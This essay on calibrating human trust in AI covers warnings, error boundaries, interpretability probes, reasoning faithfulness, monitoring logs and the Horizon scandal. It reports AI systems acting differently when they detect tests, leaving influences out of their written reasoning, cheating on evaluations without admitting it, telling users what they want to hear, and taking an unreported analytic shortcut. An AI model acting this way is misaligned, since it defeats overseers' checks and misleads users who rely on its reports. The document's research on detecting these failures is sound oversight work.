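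*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues that brought models' expressions of doubt closer to their actual uncertainty. But better wording can't make up for a model's lack of information about when it is wrong. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks distinguished their successes from their failures no better than chance.

### Warnings about mistakes

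Users cannot tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, but they may look more carefully because of it. Vicente and Matute tested this with a fictitious disease. Participants sorted pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with recommendations from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong about all ten pictures with 40% dark cells and right about the other 50.

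Before the task, the researchers told some of the 175 participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. On the ten pictures where the AI was wrong, the average error rate was 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group given no figure. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure was significant, and only in the second half of the trials with AI help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

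In a second experiment, half of 198 participants read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misjudged about 17% of the pictures where the AI gave bad advice, compared with about 30% for the other half. In the first experiment, warned participants did no worse on the pictures where the AI was right, which suggests that the warning did not make them reject good advice.

A warning should have this kind of selective effect, but the task made it easy to achieve because anyone who looked carefully could usually see which colour was more common. A warning would do less for someone asking about foreign tax law, who may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one however hard they look. Even in the easy colour task, a third experiment found that people with a warning and AI help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

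Knowing the error rate wasn't enough to stop people from following wrong recommendations either. In the first experiment, participants who had received no figure followed the wrong recommendations most often, even though their later estimate of the error rate (22.3%) was closer to the true rate (16.7%) than either of the other groups' estimates.

### Telling users about specific weaknesses

A more specific notice might help users decide which answers to doubt. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes an experiment in which 418 people in the UK each assessed 15 results from an AI system that examined photographs of skin for melanoma. They saw a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, different groups saw examples of confident results, unconfident results, both or neither. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating,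 blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

Neither examples of the system at its best nor examples of it at its worst made a clear difference. Participants who learned about the weakness rated individual results differently from those who had seen no examples, but the effect was inconsistent and did not appear in their general trust in the system. Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

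The participants had little chance to learn, because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. The notice was also hard to apply. It said that a small change to a photograph could alter the result, but they saw only one version of each photograph, so they couldn't tell which results would have changed.

On average, the set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in individual results was from the system's actual performance. The information they received beforehand accounted for about 3%, so the researchers conclude that the cases mattered much more. But much of the variation between sets would arise even if the cases didn't affect trust, because the system performed better on some sets than on others. If everyone reported 70% trust, they would be exactly right about a set on which the system was 70% accurate and 20 points too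 high on one where it was 50% accurate. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Users may learn more by exploring a system's mistakes than by reading about them. Robert Hoffman studied this with the psychologists Gary Klein and Shane Mueller in an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Afroogh and colleagues describe Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems that generated explanations. The analysis distinguishes showing which features a system used from showing examples of its failures, diagnosing those failures, and letting users explore the system or adapt its explanations interactively. Interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding, but few of the systems offered it. A user who can blur a photograph and watch the result change learns how much blur matters for that photograph, which is information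 the notice in the skin experiment couldn't provide.

### When a less accurate system is more useful

Bansal and several of the same colleagues had earlier introduced the term *error boundary* for the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Users can work around a system's mistakes more easily if this boundary is simple enough to remember and does not change.

Suppose one version of an assistant is 95% accurate and makes all its mistakes on a recognisable kind of request, which accounts for 100 requests in every thousand. An update raises its accuracy to 97%, but the remaining mistakes can now occur on any request. As before, a check takes one minute and a missed mistake wastes ten:

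| Version | What the user checks | Mistakes missed | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 95% accurate | The 100 risky requests | 0 | 100 |
| New, 97% accurate | Nothing | 30 | 300 |
| New, 97% accurate | The same 100 requests as before | 27 | 370 |

The old version is more useful even though it makes more mistakes. If the user checked none of the new version's answers, it would need to be 99% accurate to be as useful as the old one. A user who doesn't know that the boundary has moved does worst, because they keep checking answers that are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

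A developer could therefore sometimes help users more by limiting a system's mistakes to the kinds of cases where users already expect them than by making the system slightly more accurate. This is most practical for a system with a narrow job. The mistakes of a general assistant, like those on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, may have no boundary that is simple to describe.

### Making people decide first

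Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, such as making people wait for an explanation or commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this made people accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, which offset some of the benefit. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may discourage companies from using them.

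People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice can still give it up. In the skin study, doctors who were right at first abandoned their answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong. Their first answers still showed the researchers what they thought before the advice influenced them.

Forcing also uses up much of the time AI saves. If a user needs five minutes to answer a request alone, answering a thousand would take 5,000 minutes, ten times the time they would lose by checking nothing. Forcing makes more sense for a few high-stakes decisions, or for a random sample of routine ones, where the user's own answers would also show how often the system disagrees with them.

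### Systems that respond to the user's trust

A system could instead intervene only when the user seems to trust it too much or too little. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot to test this idea. The software estimates the user's trust, *H*, from their ratings and from whether they accept its answers. It estimates its own trustworthiness, *M*, from evidence about its performance. Both run from 0 to 1, and the software calculates the gap

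Δ = *H* − *M*.

If Δ is above a threshold, it treats the user as overtrusting and warns them to check the output. If Δ is below the negative of that threshold, it treats them as undertrusting and tells them the system generally performs well. It can also have the chatbot explain or correct its answer.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps in total. Without the participants' knowledge, a researcher supplied the evidence about the chatbot's performance and chose many of the interventions. The test therefore can't establish which interventions work, but it did expose several problems with the design.

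The software took its first estimate of *M*, 0.925, from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the software classified all 15 as undertrusting before they had asked the chatbot anything. They may have been right to be cautious, since a general knowledge score is weak evidence of how well a model analyses a legal dispute. A system that responds to this classification by telling users to rely on the chatbot more could create overtrust.

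The thresholds did not work as intended either. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, so that the software would intervene more readily. But the estimated gaps were smaller for those tasks, and the software called for intervention on 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance.

Warnings on their own had almost no visible effect. When the chatbot classified someone as overtrusting and showed only a warning, its estimate of their trust didn't change on 21 of 26 steps. This contrasts with Vicente and Matute's results, but they counted how many wrong recommendations people followed. The chatbot estimated trust from acceptance and ratings, which might not change even if someone read an answer more carefully.

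The design also called for explanations when users trusted the chatbot too much. Explanations that added context raised estimated trust on three of four such steps, and the gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed on only one. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps where the researcher used them. But the software counted every correction as evidence that the chatbot was more trustworthy, so the gap could close even if the user's judgment didn't improve.

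Ding and colleagues conclude that a single difference between two scores discards too much information. It does not show whether the user or the system is responsible for the gap, or which part of the system's work the user distrusts. For example, participants tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not inaccurate answers to questions with a clear correct answer.

Better estimates of the user's trust would not solve the main problem. To detect that someone trusts an answer too much, the software needs an accurate estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and if it had one, it could simply show it to the user.

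### Failures that nobody has found

Developers can't warn users about a failure mode, teach them where the system makes errors, or correct their trust in a particular kind of answer until someone has discovered the failure. Even an explanation that people can check helps only if they can recognize a mistake, such as a route that goes through a wall.

Confidence scores can partly avoid this problem, because the software calculates one for every answer without anyone having to identify the failure mode. In the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. A user who checked only those reviews would have caught most of the mistakes but missed the eighth, which had a higher score.

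The reliability score in the skin experiment has a similar weakness. It measures how closely the system's processing of a photograph matches its processing of the training photographs, which can help identify unfamiliar cases. But suppose most of the training photographs of melanoma came from one clinic, whose camera gave them a slight tint, and the system learned to treat the tint as a sign of melanoma. A harmless mole photographed with that camera could then get both a high melanoma score and a high reliability score, because it resembles the training photographs. The map might still highlight the mole, so nothing would look wrong to the patient. The developers could warn people about the camera only if someone had already noticed the pattern.

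## What could inspecting a model's internals and reasoning add?

People inspect a model in the hope that knowing how it produces its answers will let them foresee failures that have not yet appeared in any track record, as the driver could by knowing that the route planner used an old map. If the developers of the skin system could see that the network treats a tint as a sign of melanoma, they could warn people about the camera before it caused a wrong diagnosis.

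To predict a failure from a model's internals, someone needs a true explanation that covers the part of the computation that will go wrong, and must then work out from it which inputs will cause trouble. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists predicting a model's behaviour in novel situations among the field's unsolved problems. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, compares AI developers to early engineers, who knew that steam engines worked before thermodynamics explained how.

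### How researchers trace a computation

A model's activity on an input is a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. These numbers are hard to interpret because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a network of three neurons. If their average activity on text about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those numbers define a direction, and researchers can measure how strongly the activity on new text points that way. A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it.

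In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They then traced how features influenced one another on the way to an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

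That account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A mistaken account would probably not have predicted this, so the experiment is much better evidence than a plausible diagram. Newer tools aim to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of one such tool in *Circuits Updates*.

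### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study why a model sometimes invents facts. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball". "Can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated those familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

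The same mechanism can go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

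This explanation can give a user information that counting errors might not. Someone who tested the assistant on obscure people would see it decline every time and might conclude that it doesn't invent facts about people. The explanation gives the user a reason to test people who are famous enough for the model to recognise but about whose work it has learned few details. The explanation is incomplete, though. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal levels to change an answer.

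Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a different failure in the same model. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing, when the user also stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features linked to harm and refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Counteracting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The work is preliminary, but it suggests who else might get wrong answers, such as a safety officer whose question merely resembles a harmful one.

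In both earlier cases, people already knew about the failure, and inspection explained when it occurs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case in which inspection revealed misbehaviour that tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found the direction in its activity that represented being tested and subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. That figure is a rough estimate because subtracting a direction may disturb a model in other ways, but it still gave Anthropic a good reason not to rely on the 0% result.

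### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

A model's own account of its work can be inaccurate, which makes the model harder to inspect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that it ended in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think this mismatch arose because the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add in a different way.

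Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but those steps can omit something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens by adding hints to questions. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

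If a model's reasoning usually leaves out the hints that affect its answers, a reader learns little when it doesn't mention one. Suppose a hint affects half of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases and in no others. A mention then makes it certain that the hint affected the answer, but without one, the chance that it did falls only from 50% to 43%.

Other results make it hard to give a single rate, even for one model. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It rechecked its answers less often when it had a helpful hint, so those hints did affect it. The rate also depends on how researchers score the reasoning, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends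 on How You Measure* (2026) indicates.

Tests based on hints may also exaggerate how often models' explanations are unfaithful. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

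One reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* is that the hints were so easy to use that the models didn't need to write anything down, whereas a plan with many steps might be much harder to carry out without leaving traces in the text. Chen and colleagues accept part of this, since they limit their conclusion to settings like theirs, where the task does not require written reasoning. But more capable models can do more without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do.

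Asking a model about its behavior afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. AISI gave five leading models tasks on which they could cheat and then asked them about it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes show when to doubt its written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the answer 4, and the researchers could see that it had worked backwards from the user's figure. When they changed the figure, the reasoning ended at the new one. On a similar problem that used the square root of 0.64, which the model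 can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

This is a small example of what inspection is meant to achieve, because the explanation let the researchers predict when the model would agree with a user's mistake. A tester could have found the same pattern by changing the figure, but, as with the spoons in Shen's example, they would have had to think of trying it. The researchers could see from the explanation what to change. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they already had a clear guess about what they would find, so they haven't shown that the method works without one.

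### Predicting errors from internal activity

Researchers can also look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies wrong answers, even if it doesn't explain what causes them. They run the model on questions with known answers, record its activity, and train a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this with activity recorded before the model writes anything, so a user could get a warning before the answer.

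Some errors happen even though the right answer is present inside the model. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong value from its input, a probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read both the answer a model was about to give and the correct one, then compared the two to detect mistakes.

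For trust, it matters most whether a probe works on tasks unlike those it was trained on. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions and found that it also worked on other factual questions but did poorly on mathematics. The probe may have learned something like whether the model recognises the subject, which is little evidence of whether the model can do a calculation. Such a probe could also fail on the Karpathy question, where the model recognised the name but answered wrongly.

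A probe should also do better than signals that are easier to obtain. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six models that write code by gradually refining a whole draft. Probes found information about correctness in all six, but they had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence.

### What would a good warning signal be worth?

Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks. A probe flags 90% of the failures, but it also flags 5% of the correct outputs. Ten thousand outputs would divide like this:

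| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the alarms (90 of 585) flag real failures, because correct outputs are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber all the failures. Users might well tire of so many false alarms. But an unflagged output has only about a 0.1% chance of being a failure, down from 1%.

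If a check takes one minute and a missed mistake wastes ten, as assumed earlier, a user who checks nothing loses 1,000 minutes. One who checks only the flagged outputs loses 685, with 585 on checks and 100 on mistakes the probe missed. If the model improves and fails on only 0.5% of tasks, the same probe is no longer worth using, because a user would lose about 593 minutes by following it and 500 by ignoring it. The probe is as accurate as before, but there are fewer failures for it to find. It would still be worth using where a missed failure does much more damage.

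These calculations assume that the 90% and the 5% are correct, which users can know only if the probe has its own track record. To test the probe on 100 failures, someone must first find them by checking about 10,000 outputs. Many of these will be outputs the probe didn't flag, which it was supposed to save people from checking. If the probe catches 90 of the 100 failures, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

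New kinds of failure cause more trouble. If the probe could never detect a fifth of the failures because they were of a new kind, it would miss 28 failures in 10,000 outputs instead of ten, and an unflagged output would be nearly three times as likely to be wrong. Alarms would fall only from 585 to 567, so probably nobody would notice.

The probe can still be useful despite the regress, because a developer can test it once on behalf of millions of users, with questions whose answers are already known. But a probe measures the activity of one network, so the developer has to repeat the work whenever the model changes. A probe that merely correlates with past errors also has the same weakness as any other track record. Developers can do better by understanding why the probe works.

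### Could a partial explanation do harm?

Sceptics worry that people will mistake a partial explanation for a complete one. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample. Suppose a developer inspects a model's computations on 40 prompts, can explain ten of them, and finds nothing wrong in those. The developer might feel reassured about the model, but failures may be more common on the other 30 prompts, where the computations were too complex to trace.

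The explanations may also be wrong. *God Help Us* reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams had mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

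Mislabeling what part of a model does can lead to wrong predictions about the model's behavior. Researchers once described a neuron in an image classifier as responding to cats and cars. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks it responds to a V shape, which would mean that many other objects could activate it. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports Cammarata's broader claim, from October 2026, that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Cammarata estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some commentators called this a historic advance. In thezvi's view, it is important but doesn't show that researchers will soon solve interpretability. That seems right, because people who know what each part does may still be unable to predict what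 the parts will do together.

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious, or at least more practical. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks but now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey thinks this work has become more urgent because developers may soon catch fewer problems by reading what models write. The need for inspection is therefore growing faster than the evidence that it can replace other checks. According to MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be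 one defence among several.

The best reply to the sceptics is that inspection can be useful without being complete, provided people use it to find faults and not to certify that there are none. If a partial map shows that a model relies on a camera's tint, that is enough to identify a problem. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newer technique that translates a model's activity into ordinary language is already useful in audits before release, as a source of hypotheses that researchers then confirm by other means. Inspection used this way can justify trusting a model less on particular tasks, but it can justify more trust only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one.

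### What an inspection method would have to show

Before people could rely on a method in that second way, its developers would have to show several things:

- **It predicts failures in advance.** Researchers should write down which inputs will make the model fail, then test them, including on kinds of task they did not use to develop the method. The trivia probe's poor results on mathematics show why this matters.
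- **Its explanations hold in the original model.** Changing the part that supposedly causes a failure should change the output in the way the explanation predicts, as it did when "Austin" became "Sacramento". The change should not have to be far larger than anything that occurs in normal use.
- **It finds faults that other people have hidden.** *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a game in which teams looked for a secret goal that researchers had trained into a model. A team with only the access an ordinary customer has failed to find it. A further team found it from the training data and the model's outputs, without using internal features, so an inspection method should also have to beat that kind of search.
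- **It rarely finds faults that aren't there.** Inspectors should examine sound models as well, without knowing which ones they are. Otherwise a method could pass the previous test by calling every model faulty.
- **It reports what it cannot explain.** If it explains only a quarter of prompts, people should treat the rest as uninspected.
- **It keeps working when the model changes.** Developers should repeat the tests after each update. They should be especially careful if they have trained the model to avoid setting off the method's alarms, because the model may have learned to hide the signal without losing the fault.

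## What monitoring and record-keeping would let trust follow performance?

Until inspection can show that a model is sound, people have to judge it by its record, and no single user has a good record of it. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87% takes 1,800 checks per version. Someone who checks ten answers a week would need about three and a half years to make that many checks of one version, while a thousand such users who pooled their checks would need little more than a day.

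Pooling records also reveals faults that no single user could see. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions ten journalists who asked New York City's official chatbot the same question in 2024 and got different, incorrect answers. A journalist who saw only one answer could not have told that the chatbot was inconsistent.

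### What a usable record takes

Monitoring starts with a log of what the user asked, what kind of task it was, what the system did, and which version of the system did it. The version record must cover the whole product, including the settings and software around the model. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were all to those settings and software, so a log that identified only the model might not have shown them.

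A log doesn't show whether an answer was right, so someone has to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month and users complain about 40 of them. The provider picks 500 answers at random, has experts check them, and finds that 15 are wrong. That suggests about 3,000 wrong answers in the month (with 95% confidence, between 1,700 and 4,900), so users complained about roughly one in 75 of them. Complaints are also a biased sample, because people report only the mistakes they notice, and a plausible tax rate that is two years out of date is easy to miss.

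If one answer in a hundred concerns foreign tax law, a random sample of 500 will contain only about five such answers. The provider therefore needs a separate random sample for each kind of task that matters. To put the failure rate for one kind below 1%, the sample needs about 300 answers, all of them correct. The checkers must also be accurate. If a system fails on 1% of tasks and the checkers wrongly reject 2% of its correct answers, they will measure a failure rate of about 3%. The Princeton University researchers had a similar problem with benchmarks, where wrong answer keys distorted their measurements of reliability.

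Random checks will usually miss rare disasters, so the provider depends on users to report them and on a log detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

The record also has to stay current as the system changes. In their advice to the US government on AI agents, the Princeton researchers recommend retesting an agent at regular intervals, because an update can change its reliability without changing its accuracy. If the provider runs the same tasks several times before and after each update, it can find some new faults before users do.

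Software can also raise an alarm when the mix of tasks shifts, for example if 2% of the test questions were about foreign tax law and the share in actual use climbs to 20%. The alarm would mean that the test results are a less reliable guide to the answers than before, not that the answers are wrong. It can detect only differences that someone thought to measure. For example, an alarm that tracked the subject of each photograph would not react to a slight tint from a new camera.

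### Why incident counts mislead

Newspapers and public databases usually report AI failures as a list of incidents. Suppose one assistant has 60 serious incidents and a competitor has 12. If people used the first 3 million times and the second 200,000 times, the rates are 20 and 60 per million uses, so the second is three times as likely to cause a serious incident in any given use.

Dividing by the total number of uses is still not enough if the mix of tasks differs. Here is how two versions of an assistant might do in 10,000 checked tasks each:

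| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90 failures in 9,000 (1%) | 40 failures in 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Hard tasks | 200 failures in 1,000 (20%) | 750 failures in 5,000 (15%) |
| All tasks | 290 failures (2.9%) | 790 failures (7.9%) |

The new version is better at both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is nearly three times as high because people give it more of the hard tasks. A user who saw only the overall rate would trust it less than the old version, although they should trust it slightly more on any given task.

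Incident rates also depend on how often people report problems. A provider that adds a "report a problem" button may receive twice as many reports the next month even if the system has not changed. Only the random sample can show whether failures have increased.

### Learning from pilots' mistakes

The best-known system for collecting reports of failures is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe dangerous situations, including ones they caused themselves. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days. People can therefore admit near misses they would otherwise have reason to hide, and analysts can notice when several crews have made the same mistake.

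In its submission, Princeton University credits aviation's confidential reporting system with enormous gains in safety and proposes a similar one for AI agents. Each report would carry standard labels, such as whether the agent was inconsistent or misjudged its own chance of success. The submission gives no figures for the gains, and flying has also become safer for many other reasons. But the idea seems sound, because an independent body that promises confidentiality can learn things that people would not tell the manufacturer or the regulator.

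The comparison with aviation fails in three important ways. Pilots have trained for years to know what an aircraft should do and are on board when it does something else, but someone who asks an assistant about a contract may never learn that the answer was wrong. Engineers modify an aircraft type slowly and document each change, so last year's reports still apply to most of the fleet, while a report about a hosted model may describe a version that no longer exists. Voluntary reports can't give a failure rate in either field. Airlines and authorities make up for this by counting flights separately, but AI providers don't have to publish how often people use each version for each kind of task.

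AI providers have one advantage over aircraft makers. When a user reports a new kind of failure, the provider can search its logs for the same pattern in other users' sessions, including those of users who noticed nothing. To do this, the provider must keep the logs and be willing to look for failures in them.

### The Horizon scandal

The British Post Office shows what can happen when an organisation does not share the records it holds. Its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for any shortfalls Horizon showed, and it prosecuted many of them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions. The Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon that branch staff could not see, but it did not disclose them.

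A shortfall in one branch could mean that the sub-postmaster had stolen money, made a mistake or been affected by a software bug. Sub-postmasters could not easily tell which, because they saw only their own accounts, and many later recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble. A record of shortfalls across all branches could have distinguished between these explanations. If three branches normally report an unexplained shortfall in a week and 30 do so in the week after a software update, the update is a much more likely cause of the increase than a sudden rise in theft.

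An automated system needs good logs, and people accused on the basis of its output need a way to get them. Peter Fraser, the judge in the civil case that sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office, found that Fujitsu held a complete and accurate record of what had happened in each branch, down to the keystrokes. Fujitsu was contractually obliged to supply this data but charged the Post Office for it, which may be one reason the Post Office did not always obtain it.

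Courts made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's records in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission recommended that courts presume a computer reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that in principle it does not take much to rebut the presumption, and the party relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the necessary evidence. The courts in effect began with a strong prior in favour of Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could have changed it.

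Fraser's judgment in December 2019 showed that Horizon had not been reliable, and Parliament overturned convictions by statute in 2024. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made it easier to withhold evidence. The ministry accepts that changing it would put more of the burden on the party that supplies the evidence.

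### Do courts still presume that computers work?

The presumption remains in force despite the scandal. The government asked for expert views in January 2025, and in March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a replacement in the House of Lords. Under her amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. According to Lord Arbuthnot, the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

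Those rules have changed little so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on evidence from computers, but only on encouraging compliance with existing conditions. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, came into force in October and did not change the part on hearsay evidence, where that item belonged.

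Ministers have mainly objected that almost every prosecution uses some computer evidence, so proving that each device worked would cause long delays. Chakrabarti's version would largely avoid these delays, since nobody would have to prove that a text message is reliable if both sides accept it. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister saying that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols and that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He observed that both countries' criminal courts still function.

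The March debate also shows why old records matter. Lord Beamish described Capture, a floppy-disk system that some branches used before Horizon. When he first raised it, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners had to piece together how it had worked. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how a person could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system, a question she thought AI made more urgent. A defendant accused on the basis of an AI system's output would need to know which version produced the evidence and how often that version had been wrong on similar cases. A court could obtain that information later only if someone had recorded it at the time.

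### Watching agents in a laboratory

Even people with full access to the logs may struggle to use them. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they divide oversight into steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it in real time, and auditing its work afterwards.

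In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to work out how fast each fly moved with a small light on and off, and then average the results. Its final figures were within the accepted range, so an automatic check would have passed them. When the scientists went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another video, but a record of outcomes alone would have counted it as a success. Some of the random checks should therefore examine how the system reached its result.

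That kind of audit takes time. In a separate study that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agents to summarise their reasoning does not solve the problem, because their summaries may be incomplete or false.

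Real-time monitoring has to cope with the same volume of material while the agent is still working. Passi and Singh think monitoring tools should mostly show the few signs that matter. Their example is a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If the lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph would look normal if the agent had shifted every label one video frame too early or too late. This can easily happen because one of the programming languages involved counts from zero and the other from one. The laboratory also examined its agents' work after each run rather than live, so the example shows what a useful warning sign looks like more than it shows that people could act on one in time.

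Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The scientists disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, perhaps badly, but long ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, and one worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the task. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones. Logs that will be pooled should include the instructions, because success with an expert's detailed instructions is weak evidence of how the agent will do with a beginner's single sentence.

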